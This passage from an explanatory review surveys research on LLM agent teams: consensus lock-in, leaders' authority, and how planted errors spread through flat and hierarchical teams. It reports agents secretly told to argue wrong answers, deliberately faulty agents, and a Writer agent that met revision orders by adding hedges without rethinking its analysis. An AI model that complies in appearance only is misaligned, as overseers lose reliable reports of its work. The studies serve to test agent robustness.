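The decisive evidence may also be spread across the team, rather than held by one agent as in the cases so far. Suppose all five shop agents know the same two facts in favour of the rewrite, and each also knows a different fact against it. Together they have two facts for and five against, but each agent sees two for and one against. All five therefore favour the rewrite at first, though none has reasoned badly. The group learns of all five objections only if its members mention what they alone know, and they have little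 reason to do so after a unanimous first vote.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in August 2026. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), all the agents had the same information supporting a wrong choice, and each also had a unique piece of evidence for the right one. More capable models seemed to do better, and the failures resembled those of human groups.

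In one version of Pappu and colleagues' election task, each agent knew something different about one candidate. When nobody knew who knew what, the team's error was 66% larger than that of an agent with all the information. When the team did know, its error was 17% larger, a difference within the margin of error. This was a much bigger improvement than telling a team who its single expert was. On the moon and sea tasks, though, knowing who knew what made little difference.

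These tests are relevant to teams that continue a failing plan because no member has seen enough to know it is failing. Making the agents more independent-minded would not help unless they also shared what they knew.

### Groups without dissenters

A group that is wrong can change course if some members disagree with the plan. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, measured how often disagreement persists. The task was a classic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The group must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get it wrong at first.

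Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat mode and 96% of the time in reasoning mode.

Shao also kept the agents from seeing one another's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, and agreement on a wrong answer from 32% to 5%, so most agreement of both kinds came from exchanging messages. In reasoning mode, the agents agreed 91% of the time without contact, always on the right answer, probably because the model knew the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

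In a small trial with a classroom discussion on the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents instead held on to their first opinions more than people did, so the card puzzle result may not carry over to questions without a right answer.

Shao's groups received no bad news after agreeing. But in experiments with people, Greitemeyer and colleagues found less escalation in groups with real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A flat agent group may no longer have real disagreement by the time a plan starts to fail.

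### Wrong majorities that stay wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, come closest to studying persistence in flat groups, because some of their groups received a correction and ignored it. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical and financial questions, ethical judgements and programming, and examined 3,211 multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

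On the six sets of tasks for which majorities were tracked, about 61% of discussions began with a wrong majority. Two-thirds of these ended wrong, compared with only 9% of those that began with a right majority. Wrong majorities recovered 61% of the time on medical questions but 11% of the time on ethical ones. There was no control for agents revising their answers alone, so discussion may not have caused all of these recoveries.

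Pitre and colleagues used a language model to label what went wrong in each discussion and compared the failures with 500 discussions that ended correctly:

| Problem | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Groups that failed made reasoning errors about as often as groups that succeeded, but they were much more likely to have agreed too early or to have kept a mistaken reading of the question from round to round. Part of this difference follows from how the groups were labeled, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition kept its mistake. The order of events is more informative. After a premature consensus, groups ignored a correction 16.5% of the time, 1.6 times as often as comparable groups at the same stage. Pitre and colleagues caution that this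 does not show that early agreement caused groups to ignore corrections.

These groups ignored corrections, as a team does when it persists in a failing plan, but they had only talked for a few rounds and had no work to discard if they changed their answer. The results therefore show lock-in without sunk costs. A team halfway through rewriting code might be harder to move, or easier if a failing test is harder to ignore than a peer's objection.

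Access to evidence made the biggest difference. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, letting agents search for those facts cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made groups more likely to override a member who was right. Adding a hierarchy reduced switching back and forth between answers, but it had no detectable effect on premature consensus, ignored corrections or the overall failure rate.

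## How a leader's authority affects correction

A leader can overrule a wrong majority, which a lone dissenter in a flat group cannot do. But the team then depends on the leader to recognise good evidence, and if the leader misses it, the other agents may be unable to act on it. The outcome also depends on the leader's powers, such as weighing advice before a decision, directing the discussion, or ordering agents to revise their work. Researchers have mostly tested these powers by measuring accuracy or writing quality, not by giving a team bad news about a plan it has already started.

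### Vague agreement and sharp agreement

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, simulated teams of simple learning agents, without language models. In each round, every agent chooses one of several actions. One action is the best, but agents also earn more when their choices match:

payoff = *v* × [1 − χ(1 − *F*)]

*v* is the value of the action, *F* is the fraction of the other agents that chose it, and χ is how much coordination matters, from 0 to 1. If χ is 0.5 and half of the other agents chose the same action, the agent gets 75% of *v*.

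Each agent then updates its beliefs about how good the actions are. It first learns from its own payoff, then mixes its beliefs with the average of the others' beliefs, giving its own a weight of *w*. In a flat team, *w* is 0.5 for everyone. A hierarchical team is the same except that the leader's *w* is 1, so the leader influences the others without being influenced by them. The leader knows no more than they do and cannot give orders. Koçak and colleagues also simulated a "crowd" of agents that ignored one another's beliefs.

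Agents in a crowd tended to settle too early on whatever had worked for them individually. Flat and hierarchical teams did this less, but flat teams often kept exploring even after finding a good combination of actions. In hierarchical teams, the leader changed its choices less often than the other members did, which made it easier for them to coordinate with it. These teams reached good results sooner, but risked settling on a combination that wasn't the best.

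Agachan and colleagues compare flat teams with led teams by how similar the agents' beliefs become and how strongly those beliefs favour one option. Agents in a flat team agree on a vague, averaged position, while agents with a leader come to hold very similar beliefs that strongly favour one option.

Agents that share a slight preference for one option may still choose differently. In the simulation, an agent chooses an option with a probability proportional to *e*^(*b*/τ), where *b* is how attractive the option seems and τ sets how random the agent's choices are. Suppose five agents choose between plans A and B, with τ at 0.1. If all five rate A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, each picks A 73% of the time, and all five pick it in only 21% of rounds. If they rate A at 0.90 and B at 0.10, all five pick A in 99.8% of rounds, even if B is the better plan.

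The five shop agents show how the team can adopt its leader's mistake. Suppose the rewrite is failing and no new results arrive, so the agents' beliefs change only as they influence one another. The table shows the team's eventual consensus on the probability that the rewrite should continue.

| First opinions | Flat group | Leader-led team |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 0.80, the other four 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
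| Leader 0.10, the other four 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

In the flat group, the "leader" is just another member, and the group settles on the average belief. In the leader-led team, everyone ends up with the leader's belief. Each of the other agents puts only an eighth of its weight on the leader's belief, but the leader never changes its belief, so the others gradually adopt it. In the top row, four agents that were right to want to stop all favour continuing after seven rounds.

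If the agents defer completely to a leader, the team is wrong as often as the leader is. If five agents each err 30% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 16% of the time. In that case, deferring to a leader is more accurate than voting only if the leader errs less than 16% of the time.

If these results carried over to LLM agents, flat groups would drop sound plans too readily and leader-led teams would stay too long with poor ones. Barkett and colleagues found the opposite in their pairs, where peers escalated far more often than pairs in which one agent decided. The settings differ a great deal, since the simulated agents act separately and learn from many payoffs, while the peers made one joint decision after a short conversation.

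### Weighing advice

In the simulation, the leader ignores everyone else. An LLM agent that reads advice before deciding can have the opposite weakness of following the majority.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a "representative" agent that made the final decision after reading answers and reasons from five peers. The questions had known answers and covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. Ko and colleagues secretly told some peers to argue for a wrong answer.

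Most models' accuracy held up with one or two wrong peers but collapsed when three of the five were wrong. With all five wrong, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. A majority vote among the peers would also fail once three were wrong, so giving one agent the final say added little protection. Using a reasoning model as that agent did not remove the problem.

Wrong peers also lowered accuracy more when they ran on more capable models. Even a single wrong peer lowered it more when it wrote several paragraphs than when it wrote one sentence. A leader might therefore give more weight to a long defence of the rewrite than to the tester's one-line measurement.

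By contrast, the leaders in Zhu and colleagues' foreign-policy groups seldom changed their minds. They had already stated a position, whereas Ko and colleagues' representative had no earlier answer to defend. A leader may be too easy to sway if it starts without an opinion and too hard to sway once it has committed to one, but nobody has compared the two cases in the same experiment.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in three senior roles based on real institutions. They wrote the subordinates' material in advance so they could change one part of it and see how the senior agent responded. Some senior agents received a short prompt with their title and task, and others also received a list of their duties.

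| Senior role | Failure | Short prompt | With duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair at an academic conference | Followed a majority of vague reviews against the paper's real outcome | 48% | 28% |
| Supreme Court judge | Repeated a planted error about the case's history | 2.9% (both prompts combined) | |
| Chair of a parliamentary inquiry | Cited a witness's claim without either of its stated limitations | 47% | 33% |

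The conference task is the closest to the shop tester's situation. Three vague reviews argued against the paper's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents could also read the whole paper. With the short prompt, Claude Opus 5 followed the vague majority 20% of the time and GLM-5.3 71% of the time.

Following the majority was not always a mistake, because the real decision may have been wrong. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with that decision 31% of the time, so the reviews accounted for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. The reviews accounted for no points for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made almost no difference.

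The agents did respond to the quality of the reviews. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, agents agreed with the detailed reviews more often than they would have from reading the paper alone. But vague reviews could outweigh detailed ones when there were more of them. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, agents given the short prompt followed a vague majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

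A second level of authority corrected very little. One agent recommended a decision as area chair, and another made the final decision as program chair. With the short prompt, the final decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. With instructions for the program chair to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, the two still matched in 891 of 939.

The judges did much better, probably because they could check the planted false statement against a correct case record. They may also have remembered the cases from training. However, judges given the short prompt openly rejected the false statement in only 9% of rulings, compared with 25% when the prompt listed their duties. In a working team, a leader that ignored a mistake without correcting it could leave the other agents relying on it.

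A leader that omits a result's limitations could push the team toward either keeping or abandoning a plan. If a worker reports that the rewrite made searches faster "in a test of ten pages", leaving out the quoted words makes the plan look better than it is. Leaving the same words out of a negative result could make the team abandon a sound plan. It is uncertain how often limitations are dropped, because three human readers of the same sample gave estimates ranging from 14% to 85% of cited claims.

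Listing the duties also made agents reject some good advice. When three detailed reviews supported the paper's real outcome, the agents' agreement with them fell from 99% to 91%. Xie and colleagues did not give the same material to agents without a senior role, so their results do not show that authority caused any of the failures.

### Directing discussion

A leader can also affect correction without having an opinion of its own, by deciding when the team should keep discussing and when it should stop. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, compared flat discussion with three leadership styles. In each style, the leader was a fixed set of rules for steering a team of three agents:

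- A **transactional** leader accepts answers that match the current majority, sends the others back for revision, and ends the discussion once two of the three agents agree.
- A **transformational** leader states a common goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore.
- A **situational** leader reopens the discussion if the agents' answers differ, or if they agree but their reasons seem to conflict. Otherwise it behaves like a transactional leader.

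The agents first answered each question independently. Kwak reused these first answers under every style, so any difference in the final answers came from what happened afterwards. The questions covered common sense, the most likely explanation of an event, and whether people had behaved acceptably.

Kwak measured lock-in as the share of runs in which the final answer matched the first majority. High lock-in is harmless if the first majority is usually right, so it also matters how often a team corrects a wrong first majority (recovery) and how often it abandons a right one (breakage).

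| Style | Recovery | Breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Transactional | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Transformational | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Situational | 14.0% | 4.1% |

Teams under transactional leadership nearly always kept the first majority's answer. In a further test with five agents, every run under this leadership ended with the answer the majority had given at the start, a lock-in of 1.000 for all three models on both sets of questions. Lock-in was slightly lower in flat groups of five, between 0.883 and 0.947.

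The figure of 1.000 follows almost directly from the leader's rules, because a leader that uses the majority's answer as its standard cannot discover that the majority is wrong. The figure shows how a team can have a supervisor and a revision process and still correct nothing, but it doesn't show that LLM agents defer to leaders in general.

Exploring has a cost as well as a benefit:

gain in accuracy = (share of first majorities that are wrong × recovery) − (share that are right × breakage)

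Across the main experiments, about 29.5% of first majorities were wrong. Situational leadership therefore raised accuracy by 0.295 × 14.0 − 0.705 × 4.1, or about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for flat discussion. If fewer than about 23% of first majorities had been wrong, situational leadership would have lowered accuracy.

Exploring helped much more than average in one case. When Llama 4 Scout judged people's behaviour, the first majority answer was wrong 57% of the time. Situational leadership corrected 28.5% of these errors, compared with 4.1% for flat discussion, and raised accuracy from 43.3% to 51.3%. Of the twelve combinations of model and task that Kwak tested, this was the only one in which a leadership style clearly beat flat discussion.

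Kwak argues that exploring helps only when the first majority is often wrong, the agents can find the right answer, and ordinary discussion does not already find it. Gemma 4 did not meet the second condition when it judged people's behaviour. Its first majorities were wrong just as often on that task, but situational leadership corrected only 4% of them. The third condition failed on competition mathematics, where flat discussion by Gemma 4 corrected 76% of wrong majorities and situational leadership corrected 39%.

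The same intervention by a leader could correct a team's answer or make it wrong. In one run, two agents thought it was acceptable to drag a partner to a film and one thought it was unacceptable, the right answer according to the test. The leader told all three to explore, and the team moved to the right answer. In another run, all three agents correctly said that it was unacceptable to feed a pet leftovers against a vet's advice. Their reasons seemed to conflict, so the leader reopened the question, and all three changed to a wrong answer.

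Most of the recoveries depended on visible disagreement. When Kwak stopped the leader from reopening two-to-one splits, Llama's recovery rate fell from 28% to 7%. This seriously limits a leader's ability to correct failing plans, because a team may have agreed unanimously on the plan before the results turn bad. Shao's groups, for example, often lost their dissenters during discussion. A leader that waits for disagreement could then fail to reconsider the plan, unless it also treats a poor test result as a reason to do so.

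Replacing the rules with an LLM leader did not help. Kwak let an agent read the team's answers, write whatever guidance it liked and decide when to stop. With gpt-oss-120b, the results were about the same as a vote on the first answers. With Gemma 4, accuracy was 5.7 to 8.3 points below the vote's on all four sets of tasks. Llama's small gains could be due to chance. The leaders could correct the team but lacked a good way to tell when it needed correcting.

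### Ordering revision

A leader can improve an answer by ordering a revision, even without knowing what is wrong with it. On the mathematics questions, removing the transactional leader's power to order revisions cut accuracy from 72% to 64% for Llama and from 90% to 82% for Gemma. Kwak suggests that agents tend to notice errors in numerical answers when they look at them again. Flat discussion did slightly better than the full transactional style, at 74% for Llama and 94% for Gemma, so the agents did not need a leader's order to benefit from another look.

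The best evidence on longer written work comes from Agachan and colleagues, who compared teams whose Manager could order revisions with teams whose Manager could only comment. Both kinds of team wrote reports on the same 43 laptops. For each laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams, so differences between models could not explain the results. Five LLM judges scored the reports from 1 to 5.

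The flat teams scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.72 compared with 4.62), mainly because their strategic analysis was deeper. They also scored about 0.09 points higher on clarity of writing because they were more concise. The reports were about the same length, but those from hierarchical teams contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more text in total, counting the agents' messages.

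The hierarchical teams' first drafts contained about as many hedges as the flat teams' reports. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised its draft, the second draft had nearly two more hedges per thousand words than the first. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier text, and none was a substantial rewrite. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the Writer complied with the order by softening its claims and adding qualifications, without reconsidering the analysis.

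The same habit could keep a failing plan going. If a leader told the shop agents to revise their plan, they might return the same plan with an added paragraph about risks. The order would appear to have worked, but the team would still be following the failing plan. The laptop reports are only indirect evidence of this, since they did not involve a failing plan.

Some of the extra hedging may have made the text more accurate. The Critic in each team could check claims against customer reviews and label them verified, partly verified or unverified, and the Writer may have softened its wording in response. The list of hedging words can't be used to distinguish justified caution from evasion.

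The effect of revisions is also unclear. Each revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity, but the Manager chose when to order revisions and may have picked the weakest drafts. Excluding three runs in which the Manager asked for more revisions than the rules allowed roughly halves the drop. In the 11 runs where the Manager ordered no revisions, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

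The judges' scores are another weak point, because the five judges agreed poorly on how good each report was. Their agreement was 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for usefulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed better on which of two paired reports was more useful. The difference in usefulness remained when Agachan and colleagues left out any one judge, but the difference in clarity became statistically uncertain when they left out any one of three particular judges.

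Two human readers compared pairs of reports on 20 laptops without knowing which team had written which, and the results were inconclusive. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons (54%). One reader chose it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. The evidence that revision changed the wording is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the reports worse for people.

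### Can the leader check the answer?

Agachan and colleagues propose that a leader's authority to order revisions helps when the leader can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment could not test this because the Manager had almost no factual mistakes to correct. The laptops' specifications were the only part of the reports with a clear right answer, and 85 of the 86 reports restated them all correctly.

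Experiments on questions with known answers offer a partial test. Muralidharan and colleagues found that flat teams were more accurate than leader-led ones in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task:

| Model | Common sense | Strategy questions | Social situations | Implicit hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66 / 50 | 61 / 55 | 49 / 42 | 38 / 32 |
| Llama 8B | 79 / 69 | 67 / 51 | 54 / 44 | 44 / 39 |
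| Mistral 7B | 71 / 64 | 63 / 57 | 52 / 45 | 36 / 41 |
| Qwen 7.5B | 85 / 75 | 61 / 52 | 68 / 54 | 49 / 42 |

Each pair of figures gives the percentage correct for flat teams, then hierarchical teams. The flat teams' average advantage is 8.2 points in the table but 5.3 in the statistical test. The mismatch is larger for social situations, where the average gap is 9.5 points in the table and 0.9 in the test. The tests may have used a different mix of team sizes or rounds. Flat teams did better overall, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

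The flat teams' advantage was statistically significant on common sense and strategy questions, whose answers are relatively clear-cut, but not on the two social tasks. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which leaders help whenever a question has a right answer. A right answer helps a leader only if the leader can recognise it, and the leaders here were small models that could consult only the question, the other agents' answers and their own knowledge.

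*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on two tasks that supplied written evidence. Its agents were organised like a company, with three executives who planned the work, a drafter and usually a reviewer who produced an answer, and another agent that prepared the final version. In the flat version, nearly all the agents worked together as equals.

| Task | Model | Flat | Hierarchical |
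|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several passages | GPT-5 mini | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| Reading one passage, with some unanswerable questions | GPT-5 mini | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Drawing inferences from long stories | GPT-5 mini | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 69.0 | 59.5 |
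| | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 34.0 |

On the first two tasks, a reviewer can look for the answer in the text. The stories require several steps of inference, so a wrong answer is harder to spot. On the stories, the hierarchy helped one model slightly and hurt the other two. This fits the idea that leaders help when they can check the work. The hierarchy also used 46% to 79% less text than the flat team in every comparison.

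Hierarchical teams were more likely than flat teams to correctly decline to answer when a passage did not contain the answer, which resembles stopping a bad plan. Flat teams declined in these cases at most 3% of the time, and hierarchical teams did so 19% to 37% of the time under the standard settings. This accounts for only part of the hierarchy's improvement. For GPT-5 mini, it can explain at most 20 of the 35 points gained on the single-passage task.

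Some of the hierarchy's gain may also have come from shorter answers rather than better checking. On the two passage tasks, scores depended on how many words an answer shared with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer lost points. The last agent in the hierarchy was responsible for putting the answer in the required form. Flat teams included the same role, but the agent in it had no more authority than the others. Authority, communication and the division of work all changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

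The results from Xie and colleagues also fit the explanation, since their senior agents rarely repeated an error they could check against a record but often followed vague reviews. But here too, the tasks differed in many other ways. A direct test would keep the team, the task and the leader's powers the same and vary only whether the leader can check the evidence. In the shop example, some leaders could rerun the tester's measurement before deciding, while others would see only the team's messages. If the explanation is right, leaders who can rerun the measurement should stop the failing rewrite more often, without stopping more rewrites worth finishing.

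## How errors spread through flat and hierarchical teams

Researchers who planted errors in agent teams got conflicting results on whether flat or hierarchical teams resist them better. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), hierarchical teams lost about half as much performance as flat ones. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, and hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

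Both results can be right, because the two studies introduced different faults. Huang and colleagues made one agent do faulty work, while Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between agents that were working properly. The studies also used "flat" differently. For Huang and colleagues it meant agents that talked back and forth, and for Zhou and colleagues it meant a fixed sequence of agents with an extra route for evidence. Both studies changed who reads whom along with who decides, so neither ranking isolates the effect of authority.

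### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, offer a model of what topology does by itself. It follows one false claim from agent to agent, much as an epidemic model follows an infection, and depends on three quantities:

- **The adoption rate, β**, is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one message from an agent that holds it. Adopting the claim means relying on it, not just repeating it.
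- **The correction rate, δ**, is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether through a check, second thoughts or forgetting.
- **The spectral radius, ρ(*A*)**, measures how fast the claim can multiply as messages circulate. *A* is a grid with a 1 wherever the agent in that row reads the agent in that column, and a 0 elsewhere. ρ(*A*) is the size of its largest eigenvalue.

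While few agents hold the claim, the expected number of holders is multiplied each round by about (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*). The error spreads if this factor is above 1, or equivalently if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ.

Take a team of five. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other four, and ρ is 4. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with four workers that do not read one another. One message from the hub reaches four workers, and all four replies return to the hub, so a claim can multiply by four in two rounds, or by two per round. That makes ρ equal to 2. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the factors are:

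- Star: 0.7 + 0.1 × 2 = **0.9**
- Full mesh: 0.7 + 0.1 × 4 = **1.1**

After ten rounds at these rates, the error would shrink to 35% of its initial level in the star and grow to 2.6 times its initial level in the mesh. The simple factor doesn't account for the fact that agents already holding the claim cannot adopt it again. In the full model, the error in the mesh levels off when each agent has about a 22% chance of holding it, because corrections then keep pace with new adoptions.

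The model includes topology but not authority, so the hub could be a leader or just a relay. Suppose the hub is a leader, and workers adopt its claims with probability 0.4 while it adopts a worker's claim with probability 0.025. The growth factor is still 0.9, because the geometric mean of the two rates is 0.1. But a leader's error now reaches an average of 1.6 of the four workers in the next round, while a worker's error reaches the leader only one time in 40. A team can therefore seem safe based on its growth factor and still be very exposed to its leader's mistakes.

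### The leader as filter and broadcaster

The star looked safer in the example because both structures had the same adoption and correction rates, but in practice the rates differed. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword, then counted how many agents used it in their messages over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each structure and fitted the model to the results.

| Structure | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | Growth factor | Agents reached |
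|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |

The mesh has twice the star's spectral radius, but agents in the star adopted the codeword nearly twice as readily, so the growth factors were almost equal.

The formula's threshold is a poor guide to how far an error spreads in a short pipeline. The chain's growth factor is below 1, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The threshold concerns errors that multiply as messages circulate repeatedly. Messages in a chain never return to an earlier agent, so an error cannot keep multiplying, but it can still reach most agents in a single pass. The codeword also had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it. These rates measure copying, and agents might resist a false claim about a project more.

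Xie and colleagues also planted a claim with some content, an outdated notice about moving to a new data source. They planted it in either the manager or a worker, using two software frameworks that arrange agents in a star.

| Framework | Spread from the manager | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The manager contained most errors that started with a worker, but an error that started with the manager spread to every agent. In a team of one manager and three workers, the average spread would be about a third if each agent were equally likely to start the error. In both mesh frameworks, the notice reached every agent. The star is better at containing errors that could start with any agent, but it has no such advantage when the manager is the source, as with a failing plan that the manager chose.

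Adding a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread. The notice reached every agent in five of the six frameworks tested, including some with a reviewer or quality-control role.

Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to reverse as the team builds on it. This would be directly relevant to persistence, but their measurement does not show it. They counted the rounds of contaminated work before a correction arrived, and found 1.0 when it came at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. This count measures how much work needs correcting, and it would rise with delay even if the team accepted a late correction as easily as an early one.

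### One faulty agent

Huang and colleagues' experiment dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made inconspicuous mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. Its teammates did not know it was faulty. The teams wrote programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged chatbots' answers, and each task was scored from 0 to 100.

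| Form | Systems tested | Faulty agent | Agent giving the final result | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater, solver | Judge, critic | 5.51 |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | Assistant, programmer | User, AI assistant | 10.54 |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Coder in both | Tester in both | 23.72 |

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams were resilient because a higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer. In MAD, for example, two debaters work on the same question and a judge compares their answers, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has a sound answer from the other. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code that the tester had to repair. Camel has only two agents, so the fault affected half the team.

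The advantage may therefore have come from having a spare answer, not from the judge's authority. A flat group could also have spare answers if several members solved the same problem before voting. The agent that gave the final result was never the faulty one, so the hierarchical teams were not tested with a faulty judge, even though Xie and colleagues' results suggest that an error at the top does the most damage.

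The mix of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchical teams. SPP and Self-collaboration were tested only on programming, which had the largest average loss, 22.56 points compared with 4.70 for translation. Both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks.

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on Self-collaboration and Camel, two of the more vulnerable systems. They told every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Neither requires a leader with the power to decide, so a flat group could also use them.

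### A damaged message

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 100 tasks such as online shopping, website administration and software repair. They made messages disappear, arrive late or arrive incomplete, altered their content, or replaced them with outdated ones. The three kinds of team worked like this:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to an agent that decides.
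- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs a worker, then checks its evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the same as sequential, but a second route also takes the worker's evidence straight to the agent that decides.

This flat team differs from the other two teams in having a second copy of the evidence, which left the worker before the fault could damage it. The team has no vote, and its members do not have an equal say. When the worker's evidence failed to arrive by the normal route, the flat team succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than either of the others. When the fault came earlier, before the routes split, the difference was less than one point. A supervisor with a second copy would presumably have benefited too.

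The hierarchical teams' mean success rate of 3.2% may understate how often they answered correctly, because some tasks counted a run as successful only if the required evidence came with the answer. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the answer was right but the run failed because three pieces of evidence were missing.

The second route helped least with faults that left a message looking normal. Of the failures that incomplete messages led to, 76.2% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. No failures were silent when the evidence was missing or late. Silent failures were almost as common in flat teams (16.6% of runs) as in sequential ones (17.6%). A message cut short could make a failing plan look sound, just as a leader could by leaving out a result's limitations.

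Checking the source again can help a team more than receiving another copy of a damaged message. Zhou and colleagues removed a tool result in 110 website-administration runs with DeepSeek in sequential and hierarchical teams. The team later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

### Errors that teams create themselves

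Teams can also make mistakes that a single agent would not. Error-amplification factors compare the two, but different measures with that name give very different results. One of them, the "trace-level" factor, uses the agents' transcripts to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, it was 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, 7.8 for equals that debated, and 17.2 for agents that worked separately without checking one another. This suggests that a coordinator reduces the extra work, but a factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

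The "task-level" factor divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. In the same comparison, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7% (a factor of 1.01), teams of equals that debated failed 52.3% (0.98), and teams of separate agents failed 63.0% (1.18). The published range is higher, at about 1.1 to 1.3. By this measure, checking one another's work helped, but it made little difference whether a coordinator or peers did the checking. Results also varied widely between tasks. Every kind of team did better than a single agent at financial analysis and worse at planning how to craft items in the game Minecraft.

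Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare agent teams to networks of computers that share a job. Such networks face a limit known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed at the same time on *n* machines, the job can run at most this many times faster:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

Five agents could finish up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of up to five agents on three coding projects, each with 20 subtasks. The teams sped up most on the projects with the fewest dependencies between subtasks, though usually by less than the theoretical maximum.

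In some teams, each agent had its subtasks assigned in advance. In the others, the agents chose their own and coordinated by messages.

| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Slowest agent's delay beyond the average | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The agents that chose their own subtasks edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work and started on functions before the code they depended on was ready. They were typically slower than one agent working alone. But they could take over work from a slow teammate, so one agent's delays held up the others less.

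Mieczkowski and colleagues fixed the assignments in advance instead of having a leader agent give them out, so they did not compare teams with a leader to teams of equals. They also planted no errors. Still, the trade-off could matter when a plan fails. Agents that choose their own work could move from the search rewrite to the database repair without waiting for permission, but two of them might write conflicting repairs. Agents with fixed assignments would avoid that conflict but keep working on the rewrite until somebody changed the assignments.

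### When the whole team accepts the error

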